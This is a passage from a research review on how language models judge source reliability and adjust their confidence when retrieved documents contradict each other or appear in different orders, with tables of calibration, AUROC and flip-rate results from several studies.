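| 10% | −1 | 24 | 23 |
| 25% | 4 | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 16 | 37 | 41 |
| 75% | 39 | 51 | 53 |
| 90% | 59 | 62 | 60 |
| 99% | 70 | 72 | 64 |

With the prior π fixed at 0.25, the system follows a fixed rule, but it does about as well as with the true value until nearly all contexts are right. When 50% or 75% of contexts are right, it does slightly better than with the true value, which should happen only by chance if the selector's probabilities are well calibrated. Most of the improvement comes from the notes. Without them, the system's score fell from 45.3 to 23.6, about the level of the ordinary prompt. So GRACE supports the need for separate evidence about the model's knowledge more strongly than the need for an accurate prior.

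### Finding the prior, and when it does not help

An operator does not know the true π, and Pham and Tran leave estimating it without labelled data to future work. They suggest 0.25 for unverified contexts, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and at least 0.9 for curated ones. A rough figure would often be enough. If the true π were 0.25, checking 100 contexts by hand would estimate it to within about 0.09. The system's overall score with Qwen varied by only about 2 points as π went from 0.1 to 0.5.

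A bigger difficulty is that facts from a knowledge graph are short and uniform, unlike web pages. ClashEval uses passages of prose, 89% of them altered to give a wrong answer. On this test, the system with Llama scored −29.1, while GenRead, which ignores the retrieved passage, scored −9.5. The selector gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time, and setting π to the true share reduced its expected calibration error only from 0.35 to 0.31. With Qwen, the system tied with the best existing method.

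The gains also disappear when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Without documents, Qwen answered 60.5% of yes/no questions about housing law incorrectly, and the system scored 2.0 on these questions, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary prompt. Raising π to 0.99 increased the system's score to 8.8. Out-of-date knowledge causes a similar problem. On questions about organisations, such as who runs or owns them, the system scored 16.1 points lower than the ordinary prompt when the context was right.

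A single π also treats every source alike. A search program might find reliable pages about capital cities and poor ones about diets, or a medical journal and a supplement shop on the same results page. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) estimates a separate figure for each source by checking sources against one another. The method collects each source's answers to the same set of questions and takes a vote on the answer to each question, at first with equal weights. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning ones. The method then repeats the vote, giving more weight to the more reliable sources, until the weights settle.

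In one example from Hwang and colleagues, two sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 give November 2018 as the return date of a television series, and a third with 0.89 gives November 2017. Weighting the votes by reliability produces the correct year, 2017, while a simple majority produces 2018. They also tested the estimates on real people, whose claims they compared with news articles.

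| Source | Estimated reliability | Share of claims that fact-checking found true |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| A social media account for breaking news | 0.660 | 0.738 |

These estimates are close enough to be useful, but they depend on having many independent reports. Because the first vote counts every source equally, a false claim that most sources have copied would win and make the dissenting sources look unreliable. Hwang and colleagues note that specialised topics have few sources to check against, which would apply to many medical questions.

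### Whether models can judge their sources

Even a good estimate of reliability helps only if the model uses it. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested this with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. They gathered 611 claims for which Google returned pages on both sides. For example, the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency disagreed about whether the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French team over remarks by President Macron. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of the claims.

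Since 82% of those 287 claims were false, accuracy has the same weakness as in HealthContradict. Ge and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight and would be about 45 for a program that always answered "no". They tried removing pages from low-rated outlets, ranking passages partly by credibility, and placing a description of the outlet beside each passage. The table gives macro-F1 when the models answered directly.

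| Model | No source information | Low-rated outlets removed | Credibility in the ranking | Outlet described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 61.7 | 68.1 |
| Mistral | 67.9 | 68.2 | 64.1 | 69.8 |

Source descriptions helped a little. They helped Mistral and Qwen2 more when the models reasoned before answering, and Mistral rose from 68.0 to 72.4. Ge and colleagues report a 10-point F1 gain for Llama on the full set of claims, but the best score they list for it there is 69.3, compared with 66.1 for a direct answer without source information. Ranking by credibility hurt performance because the most respected outlet may not have the passage that settles the claim. *ConflictScore* reports an even smaller benefit when the model had to judge the documents itself. Asking gpt-oss-20b to assess their trustworthiness before answering raised its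 score on a test of common misconceptions from 85.03 to 85.19.

The ratings can also be disputed. Ge and colleagues' annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, and they trusted many sources of misleading pages. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which studies how models treat news brands, describes the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. A model that agrees with these ratings has matched one professional standard, which may not reflect how accurate the outlets are.

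Models prefer some sources to others even when nobody supplies reliability ratings. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of equally plausible facts about fictional people and places, attributed to invented sources. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's claim appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's. This is an error regardless of how reliable governments are, because repeating a claim adds no evidence for it. Telling the models to ignore repetition usually failed to restore the original order, although further training of one small model removed most of the effect.

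Signs of rigour can mislead models too. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates of a quantity. In one version, an analyst reported a customer retention rate from a sample of 2,400 with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. A sample of that size should give an interval about 3.5 points wide for a rate near 75%. When the models reviewed this claim by itself, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. Yet in the conversation, impossible statistics like these gave the analyst about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did.

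Pradhan and Goley slightly overstate their case when they conclude that prompts produce general scepticism instead of discernment. They measure the analyst's influence on a scale from 0, where the model's estimate follows the other sources, to 1, where it follows the analyst. A checklist of the exact errors to look for lowered the analyst's influence on GPT-5.4 from 0.48 to 0.26 when the statistics were impossible, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 when they were valid. However, writing such a checklist requires knowing the errors in advance.

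The most direct test gives the model each source's record. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote scenarios in which two sources contradict each other. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. They then swapped the records and changed nothing else. For six of the 13 models, the table shows how often the model identified the source with the better record, and how many percentage points the swap moved its choices towards the source that now had the better record.

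| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

Taken at face value, the records give the better source's claim a probability of 7/8. If nothing else separates the two reports, a model should therefore always choose that claim, and the swap should have an effect of 100 points. GPT-6 Sol did this. Qwen3.8-27B could identify which source had been more accurate, but this did not affect its choices. The models only had to choose a side, so the test does not show whether GPT-6 Sol's confidence would be near 7/8 or near certainty.

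Prompting changed how much the records mattered. For the older Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points, and arranging them by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4. The effect stayed below 1 point throughout for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The prompt in these scenarios includes each source's record, but a consumer web page about exercise and cholesterol comes with no count of how many of its earlier claims were right.

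## Does confidence fall when evidence goes against the answer?

Suppose a model answers "yes" to the cholesterol question with confidence 0.60 and then reads a page that supports "no" with reliability 0.95. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of "yes" should fall to 0.07, so the model should switch to "no" with confidence 0.93. The confidence attached to its answer should therefore rise from 0.60 to 0.93, even though the page contradicts its first answer.

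Most studies record only the model's confidence in its final answer. This number shows how the model responded to contrary evidence when the answer stays the same, but it can reasonably rise or fall when the answer changes. The results are therefore hard to interpret unless a study separates the two cases.

### Five axioms for uncertainty

Soudani and colleagues do separate them. They compare a model's uncertainty about the answer it gives without documents with its uncertainty about the answer it gives after reading some, and they state what should happen to the uncertainty in five cases. Most of their examples ask for the name of Manchester United's stadium, with Old Trafford as the right answer and Wembley as the wrong one.

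| Axiom | Answer before and after reading | What the document does | Required uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | Old Trafford, Old Trafford | Supports the answer | Falls |
| Negatively consistent | Wembley, Wembley | Contradicts the answer | Rises |
| Positively changed | Wembley, Old Trafford | Supports only the new answer | Lower for the new answer |
| Negatively changed | Old Trafford, Wembley | Supports only the old answer | Higher for the new answer |
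| Neutrally consistent | Any answer that stays the same | Has nothing to do with the question | Stays about the same |

The axioms assume that documents are true and don't contradict themselves, so an answer that the document contradicts must be wrong. The two axioms for changed answers then follow from the requirement that wrong answers get more uncertainty than right ones. Soudani and colleagues justify the other three axioms by intuition. The assumption also excludes the case that matters most on the robustness view, where a model reads a false document and keeps a right answer.

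Soudani and colleagues tested seven measures of uncertainty, all based on ten sampled answers, on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. On average, adding any document lowered the measured uncertainty, even a document chosen for being irrelevant. The table shows this for PopQA. Their formula for semantic entropy averages the negative log probabilities of the groups of answers, so it can exceed the 2.30 maximum of the version described earlier.

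| Document | Semantic entropy, Llama 2 | Semantic entropy, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.86 | 5.66 |
| Irrelevant | 4.37 | 3.73 |
| Found by a keyword search | 3.45 | 3.68 |
| Relevant, chosen by hand | 3.19 | 3.26 |

Another measure, which roughly counts the different meanings among the ten answers, fell from 4.18 to 1.08 when Mistral read a document, whether the document was relevant or irrelevant. The irrelevant document may have had this effect because Mistral usually replied that the document did not contain the answer. Ten such replies all mean the same thing, so they would score as near-certain even though Mistral had not committed to an answer.

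These averages combine answers that changed with answers that did not. When Llama 2's answer stayed the same, an irrelevant document slightly raised semantic entropy, from 3.90 to 4.32 on PopQA. The overall fall in entropy therefore came from questions where the answer changed.

When Llama 2 repeated a wrong answer after a keyword search had supplied documents, its semantic entropy fell from 4.16 to 3.55, although the axiom requires uncertainty to rise when documents contradict the answer. This test is loose, because Soudani and colleagues treated every repeated wrong answer as contradicted, whether or not the search had found a page that contradicted it. With a relevant document chosen by hand, the fall was smaller (from 4.39 to 4.11) and not statistically significant. They got similar results when a program judged whether the documents contradicted the answer. So there is good evidence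 that uncertainty failed to rise, but weaker evidence that a real contradiction lowered it.

### A correction that mostly rewards support

Soudani and colleagues then corrected the measures by multiplying each uncertainty score by a factor that depends on the documents:

corrected uncertainty = (1.20 − α) × uncertainty

α = 0.05 × similarity of the two answers + 0.05 × support for the old answer + 0.90 × support for the new answer

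The similarity and support scores run from 0 to 1. In the most successful version, a fact-checking program called MiniCheck estimates the support. If the answer stayed the same and the document fully supports it, α is 1 and the uncertainty shrinks to a fifth. If the document doesn't support the answer at all, α is 0.05 and the uncertainty grows by only 15%.

The correction made semantic entropy much better at separating Llama 2's right answers from its wrong ones on NQ-open, a set of questions people typed into Google. The table also gives the percentage of relevant cases that satisfied each axiom.

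| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (%) | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Positively consistent | 77.4 | 88.0 |
| Negatively consistent | 33.8 | 32.5 |
| Positively changed | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Negatively changed | 36.1 | 46.9 |

Compliance with the axiom about contradiction did not improve, probably because the formula's 15% increase in uncertainty is often too small to cancel the drop that comes from reading any document. In the PopQA example, it would raise uncertainty from 3.55 to 4.08, still below the original 4.16. AUROC can rise anyway because the correction sharply lowers the uncertainty of supported answers, which are more often right.

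Soudani and colleagues conclude that AUROC improves as more cases satisfy the axioms. This holds for the axioms taken together, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, compliance with the axiom about contradiction also rose, from 35.8% to 49.8%. But on NQ-open, a version of the correction that satisfied this axiom more often (40.5%) had a lower AUROC (69.8%), so a better AUROC is not evidence that a measure responds to contradiction.

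### Stated confidence and contradictory passages

If users see a model's confidence at all, they usually see its verbal confidence. *NAACL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper named after its training method, measured verbal confidence in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model read three Wikipedia passages from an ordinary search program. Averaged over four sets of questions, the expected calibration error was above 0.4 for every model, so stated confidence differed from accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on average. AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.67.

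To find the cause, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models a passage with the correct answer and added two passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, calibration error rose the most, but average confidence hardly changed. The models apparently made more mistakes and were as confident in them as they had been in their answers when every passage was correct. Irrelevant passages raised average confidence, and they lowered AUROC almost as much as contradictory passages did.

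Steady confidence is not always a fault, though. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o passages altered in several ways. The table shows GPT-4o's average stated confidence and accuracy on 200 science questions.

| Evidence | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| Correct passage | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| About half of the correct passage | 0.948 | 0.820 |
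| Correct passage plus false versions of half its sentences | 0.977 | 0.905 |
| False versions of every sentence | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| Passage for a different question | 0.861 | 0.700 |

Adding false sentences to the correct passage lowered confidence by 0.009 and accuracy by 0.010. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models do not treat mixed evidence as counting against their beliefs. But GPT-4o still found the right answer nearly as often, so a large drop in confidence would have made its calibration worse, unless confidence fell mainly on the questions it got wrong. The test was also easy compared with judging between two web pages that each make a consistent case. A passage that says animal cells use mitochondria and then says they use chloroplasts contradicts itself, and a reader can often tell which sentence does not belong.

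When every sentence was false, GPT-4o's confidence fell by 0.050 and its accuracy by 0.055. This was the only combination of model and confidence measure for which Kim and colleagues found a significant fall in confidence. GPT-3.5's confidence sometimes rose instead. On school maths problems, a false worked solution raised its stated confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy dropped from 7.8% to 2.3%.

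Irrelevant text lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence in Kim and colleagues' study but raised it in Liu and colleagues' models. Kim and colleagues compared an irrelevant passage with no passage, whereas Liu and colleagues added irrelevant passages to a correct one. Soudani and colleagues made the same comparison as Kim and colleagues but found lower uncertainty, using only measures based on sampled answers. Kim and colleagues also tried a sampling measure, and it was the only exception to their finding that irrelevant text lowers confidence. The choice of measure may therefore explain much of the disagreement, although the models also differed.

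### Falling back on memory

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for a model that reads unreliable documents:

- Conflict independence: if any passage supports a wrong answer, the model should give the answer and confidence it would have given without documents.
- Noise invariance: irrelevant passages should change neither the answer nor the confidence.
- Parametric fallback: if no passage supports the right answer, the model should again rely on memory.

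Liu and colleagues justify conflict independence on the grounds that a model cannot reliably tell which documents are correct. Their rule is incompatible with what Soudani and colleagues require. Suppose a model keeps its answer after reading a single page that contradicts it. Soudani and colleagues want the model's uncertainty to rise, because they assume the page is true. Liu and colleagues want its confidence to stay the same, because their rule concerns false pages. A model that does not know whether the page is true cannot apply either requirement as written.

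When one page supports "yes" and another supports "no", relying on memory alone matches the Bayesian calculation only if the two pages are equally reliable, so that their effects cancel. In the table, memory alone gives "yes" a probability of 0.70.

| Reliability of the page for "yes" | Reliability of the page for "no" | Ideal confidence in "yes" | Confidence under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
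| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

Equally reliable pages don't justify equal confidence in both answers if one side has more pages. With one page for "yes" and two independent pages for "no", all with reliability 0.80, the ideal confidence in "yes" is 0.37. Liu and colleagues' controlled test also had two false passages for each correct one.

The rule also fails for questions with more than two possible answers, which make up most of the test questions. Suppose there are ten answers, and from memory the model assigns 0.40 to answer A, 0.10 to answer B and a total of 0.50 to the other eight. One page supports A and another supports B. Both pages have reliability 0.80, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. The pages cancel out as evidence between A and B. But if one of the other eight answers were right, both pages would have to be wrong, which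 is unlikely. The ideal confidence in A therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.78, even though the pages contradict each other.

Liu and colleagues used the rules to build training data. Each model wrote several responses to questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. In each response, the model judged whether each passage could answer the question and whether the passages agreed, then gave an answer and a confidence. Liu and colleagues kept about 2,000 responses in which the judgments were correct, the reasoning applied the rules, and the confidence was as close as possible to 100% for a right answer or 0% for a wrong one. They fine-tuned the models on these responses. The table averages the results over the four models and four sets of questions.

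| Method | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 | 0.66 |
| Rules stated in the prompt | 0.350 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning on answers and confidence only | 0.406 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning with judgments of the passages | 0.296 | 0.73 |

The full training reduced calibration error by 10.9 percentage points. With five passages instead of the three used in training, the reduction was 8.0 points. Stating the rules in the prompt produced about half the improvement in calibration but made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Fine-tuning without the judgments produced no improvement on average, so the gains apparently came from learning to assess the passages.

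These gains do not show that falling back on memory is the right policy. The final selection favoured confidence that matched the result, regardless of what the model would have stated without documents. The training may have worked by teaching the models to notice which passages were useful, which would help under any policy.

### When the answer changes too

Misleading text often changes a model's answer, and the model can show very little uncertainty about the new one. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite genuine passages so that they pointed to plausible wrong answers. They then sampled 15 responses per question from three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On questions that a model mostly got right without a passage but mostly wrong with the misleading one, its uncertainty scores became more concentrated at low values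 instead of rising. This happened in all three models.

A model that believes a page should be fairly sure of the page's answer, so low uncertainty after a switch is not necessarily an error. But if the model was confident in its original answer, the page must be very reliable to justify that low uncertainty. A reader who gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 should end up more than 0.90 confident in "no" only if the page's reliability is at least 0.988, so the models would have had to treat the rewritten passages as almost infallible.

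The uncertainty score complicates this reading. Zhou and colleagues computed it from the raw scores of the most likely tokens and averaged it over the most certain tokens in each response. A low value may partly reflect how easy it is to copy a name from the passage. In Fadeeva and colleagues' terms, the score could measure whether the answer is faithful to the passage more than whether it is true. Zhou and colleagues also trained classifiers on the models' internal activations, and these usually detected wrong answers better than token probabilities did. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.79. However, that comparison did not use the questions where misleading text had changed the answer.

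Some measures treat this drop in uncertainty as a good sign. Yuan, Zhang and Kao (2025), in *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, calculate

entropy reduction = entropy of answers without the context − entropy of answers with it

and treat a large reduction as grounds for confidence. If a false page turns ten varied answers into ten identical wrong ones, the reduction is large. A second component, which checks whether the answers with and without the context agree, would offset some of this. The combined score had a higher AUROC than six other measures on all five sets of questions, but Yuan and colleagues built their tests around questions that the context answers. Their result supports using the score with trusted documents and shows nothing about misleading ones.

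A model's answers can also respond too strongly to new evidence. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, compare models with a Bayesian reader using the equation

log final odds = w × log prior odds + effect of the evidence

where the odds compare two candidate answers. A Bayesian reader has w = 1, so everything it believed beforehand still counts. In arithmetic tests on nine models, w was between 0.20 and 0.65.

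In one of their examples, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. Suppose a model initially favours 127 over 137 by 9 to 1, and the report should multiply the odds for 137 by 4. A Bayesian reader would still favour 127, with a probability of 0.69. If w is 0.4, the prior odds shrink from 9 to 2.4 before the report is taken into account, and the probability of 127 falls to 0.38. The model then favours the wrong answer even though it has not exaggerated the strength of the new evidence.

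Kawada and Kellis also asked models to check proposed answers separately. In logic puzzles, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as outside evidence. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that average confidence barely moves. A contrary document can easily change a model's answer while its confidence in whichever answer it gives stays high.

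Contrary evidence can lower a model's confidence in an answer a great deal, but the size of the change may depend little on the source's stated accuracy. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* estimated probabilities from hundreds of sampled answers per question for a Qwen model and a Gemma model, each with about 2 billion parameters. Raising a predictor's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the log odds of its pick by 5.89, but the increase was 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. Telling the models that a professor thought a particular answer was wrong lowered that answer's log odds by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma, enough to reduce a probability of 0.90 to 0.29 and 0.67 respectively.

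### Trust elasticity

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, measure how far a model's opinion moves relative to the strength of the challenge. A model first rates a health claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". It then writes a counterclaim to its own position, which the researchers present back to it with a source and a type of study. The source's authority *a* runs from 1 (an anonymous Reddit user) to 4 (the World Health Organization), and the quality of evidence *e* runs from 1 (a small pilot study) to 4 (a large randomised trial). Finally, the model rates the original claim again.

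trust elasticity = steps moved towards the counterclaim / (a × e)

A negative value means the model moved away from the counterclaim. The table gives averages for three kinds of claim: clearly false, based on something real but overstated, and reasonable but worded too absolutely.

| Model | Clearly false | Overstated | Too absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
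| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

Qi and Lerman describe the models as immune to persuasion on clearly false claims. This is hard to judge from the averages because the formula divides by a × e, which shrinks any response to a strong challenge. A complete reversal, six steps from one end of the scale to the other, scores 0.375 if the source is the World Health Organization with a large trial and 6 if it is a Reddit user with a pilot study. Qi and Lerman also report, more convincingly, that Grok and Llama moved only mildly on topics such as 5G and never reversed their positions. The test covers only 12 claims, and each model wrote its own counterclaims, so some of the difference between models may come from how persuasively they write.

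High elasticity is not necessarily a fault, because a model that softens its agreement with an overly absolute claim has probably improved its answer. The stance recorded on the scale also mixes what the model believes with how strongly it believes it. Qi and Lerman tested whether elasticity was related to internal uncertainty in the two models whose token probabilities were available. In Llama, larger shifts in stance went with larger changes in uncertainty, but the correlation was only 0.19. In Qwen, elasticity correlated with the gap between stated and internal confidence, at 0.18. Correlations of this size account for less than 4% of the variation, so internal uncertainty was a poor predictor of when a model would change its stance.

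### Training confidence to follow the evidence

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, offer a different standard, which they call evidence-state calibration. Before a model answers, its confidence should match its chance of answering correctly from the evidence it has. When the evidence changes, the two should change together:

change in confidence ≈ change in success rate

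Ordinary calibration does not guarantee that a model's confidence falls when evidence goes against its answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time without a crucial document and 90% of the time with it, and the two situations are equally common. If it reports 0.50 in both, it is calibrated on average, because its overall success rate is 50%. But the user cannot tell from its confidence whether the crucial document is there.

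Their training method, SuffiCE, gives a model the same question with different subsets of the evidence and has it answer ten times from each. The model then learns to make the probability it gives to answering now, rather than seeking more information, match its success rate. Across four models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6, this lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% and raised AUROC by up to 0.16.

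Training changed the model's confidence most where evidence was plentiful but insufficient. On questions that required a chain of three paragraphs, a model given only the first two answered correctly 6% of the time. Its confidence was 0.71 before training and 0.16 after. In a medical case, a newborn's symptoms and X-ray suggested a blocked bowel, but only a biopsy could confirm the cause, Hirschsprung disease. Without the biopsy result, the model named the disease in 40% of attempts, and its confidence was 0.99 before training and 0.51 after. With the result, it named the disease in every attempt, and its confidence after training rose to 0.97.

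By this standard, GPT-4o's average response to Kim and colleagues' false passages was about right, because its confidence fell by 0.050 and its accuracy by 0.055. But its confidence was about 0.20 too high both before and after the drop.

Li and colleagues varied how much evidence a model was given and which parts, but did not include documents that contradicted each other. Extending the method to contradictions would require choosing how many of the contrary pages in the training data are true, because the model would learn to ignore such pages if they were all false and to follow them if they were all true. The proportion would have to match the setting where people use the model, and Pham and Tran found that prior hard to estimate.

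### An experiment that would settle the question

The studies of smaller open models agree that a model's confidence in its final answer is a poor indicator of whether a document was misleading. They disagree about how much contrary evidence affects a model, largely because some measure stated confidence in the final answer, while others measure the probability of a particular answer or a position on a scale. GPT-4o's confidence fell by a modest but significant amount, which leaves open whether today's strongest models behave better.

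A decisive experiment would track the probability of the model's original answer, even when the model switches to another. A researcher would start with yes/no questions that the model answers with a known confidence, then add one page that contradicts the model's answer. The researcher would state in the prompt how many of the source's last 100 reports were right. For these records to be accurate, the pages in the experiment would have to be right at the stated rates. The researcher would change the source's record while keeping the text of each page the same, much as Zhang and colleagues kept two claims fixed and swapped the records of their sources. Adding an irrelevant page of the same length instead would show how much of any change came from the extra text alone.

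For a model that starts at 0.90, the main possibilities predict different results.

| Source's record | Bayesian updating | Confidence that ignores the page | Giving way to any suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Large fall |
| 70 of 100 | 0.79 | 0.90 | Same large fall |
| 90 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Same large fall |

The researcher would measure confidence from token probabilities, repeated samples and the model's stated confidence, since these have given different results. Because the pages would be right at known rates, the researcher would also use the Brier score to compare how accurate each policy's probabilities were. The real pages in HealthContradict could be used, but the records would have to be added. A version with two opposing pages would need to be run with the pages in both orders.

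## Does confidence reveal answers that depend on document order?

Good calibration does not guarantee that a model will have low confidence in the answers that change when its documents are rearranged, as two invented models show. If it did, a system could catch this robustness failure by running the model once and checking its confidence, without trying a second order.

Both models answer the same 100 yes/no questions from pairs of contradictory pages, once in each order, and get 80 right each time. The unstable model always reports a confidence of 0.80, but gets a different 20 questions wrong in each order. The overconfident model always reports 0.99 and gets the same 20 wrong in both.

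| | Unstable model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in each order | 80% | 80% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0.19 |
| Answers that flip | 40 | 0 |

The unstable model is perfectly calibrated only because two errors cancel. When the answer to a yes/no question flips with document order, exactly one of the two answers is right, so the model's accuracy on the 40 flipped questions is 50% across both orders, and its confidence of 0.80 is much too high. On the other 60 questions the model is always right, so 0.80 is too low. Accuracy on flipped yes/no questions is 50% for any model, so a reader who does not know which order favours the truth should have a confidence of 0.50 in an answer that flips.

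Accuracy doesn't reveal instability either. Two runs that are each 80% accurate are compatible with anything from 0 to 40 flips.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a confidence measure that depends only on how hard a question is. It scored well on both standard tests, with an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, yet it would give "yes" and "no" the same confidence as answers to the same question. They also tested ten real measures on 11 language models and found that most were poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings. A measure with this weakness can assign equal confidence to "yes" in one document order and "no" in the other.

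### The same two pages in both orders

Han and colleagues ran six open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on all 920 items in HealthContradict. The table gives averages over the six models for each of the benchmark's five conditions. Confidence is taken from token probabilities.

| Documents | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 | 0.665 |
| Correct page | 91.6% | 0.057 | 0.813 |
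| Incorrect page | 42.5% | 0.456 | 0.477 |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 0.084 | 0.754 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% | 0.168 | 0.654 |

When models saw only the incorrect page, their confidence was slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. When they saw both pages, putting the incorrect one first lowered accuracy by 11.1 points and doubled the expected calibration error (ECE). In that order, four of the six models scored below the 73.5% accuracy of always answering "no".

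Han and colleagues also measured how confidence changed when they added a second page to a prompt that had only one.

| Page in the prompt | Page added | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect, placed second | −0.048 | −9.1 points |
| Correct | Incorrect, placed first | −0.060 | −20.2 points |
| Incorrect | Correct, placed first | +0.006 | +40.0 points |
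| Incorrect | Correct, placed second | −0.006 | +28.9 points |

All four additions created a contradiction, but average confidence fell noticeably only when the incorrect page was added. Han and colleagues infer that confidence often depends more on which page most influences the answer than on whether the pages disagree. The figures also imply that average confidence was only about 0.05 lower with the incorrect page alone than with the correct page alone, although accuracy was 49 points lower.

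The effect of order varied between models. Each pair of figures below gives the result with the correct page first, then with the incorrect page first.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Flip rate | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 / 61.5 | 0.145 / 0.232 | 25.1% | −0.003 |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5 / 71.3 | 0.048 / 0.022 | 16.5% | −0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 84.7 / 65.3 | 0.093 / 0.260 | 25.2% | −0.022 |
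| Qwen3-4B | 86.6 / 72.9 | 0.124 / 0.249 | 16.7% | −0.012 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1 / 75.9 | 0.074 / 0.213 | 16.5% | −0.010 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6 / 81.5 | 0.021 / 0.035 | 11.4% | −0.003 |

Because the only possible answers are yes and no, the direction of the flips can be calculated. On average, the models sided with whichever page came first on about 15% of items and with whichever came last on about 4%. Almost all of Qwen3-8B's flips favoured the first page. For Qwen3.5-9B, the two kinds of flip nearly cancelled out (about 7% and 5% of items), so its accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between the orders, which was not statistically significant. Han and colleagues describe this model as much closer to treating the two documents symmetrically, which is true of its average accuracy, but about one in nine of its answers still depended on the order.

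### Whether low confidence marks the unstable answers

Average confidence fell by only 0.011 when the incorrect page came first, while accuracy fell by 11.1 points. Confidence could still identify unstable answers despite this small drop, because a model with ideal confidence would assign 0.50 to every unstable answer in both orders and show no drop at all. A proper test compares confidence on answers that flip with confidence on answers that don't, and Han and colleagues give only one example of this kind.

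In the cholesterol example, Qwen3-8B's confidence did not reveal that its answer depended on document order. It rounded to 1.000 both when the model answered "yes" with the correct page first and when it answered "no" with the incorrect page first. The model's scores correspond to odds of about 13,000 to 1 for "yes" in the first case and 1.2 million to 1 for "no" in the second. Without any documents, the odds for "yes" were about 17 million to 1, so extreme confidence from memory did not prevent the answer from changing.

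Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama adapted for medicine, resembles the invented unstable model. Its ECE was low in both orders, yet 16.5% of its answers flipped. ECE was even lower in the order where the model was less accurate, so comparing the orders by ECE alone would make the worse one look better. In that order, the model's Brier score worsened from 0.145 to 0.194 and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.65.

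Zhang and colleagues, who built HealthContradict, found almost no difference in accuracy between the orders for the same model (79.6% and 79.8%). But about 10% of its answers changed with the order, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The two studies' results also differ for other models. Given only the correct page, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.0% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 82.8% in Han and colleagues'. Han and colleagues formatted each prompt as a chat message when the model supported it, which may explain some of the difference. If so, the measured effect of order depends partly on formatting.

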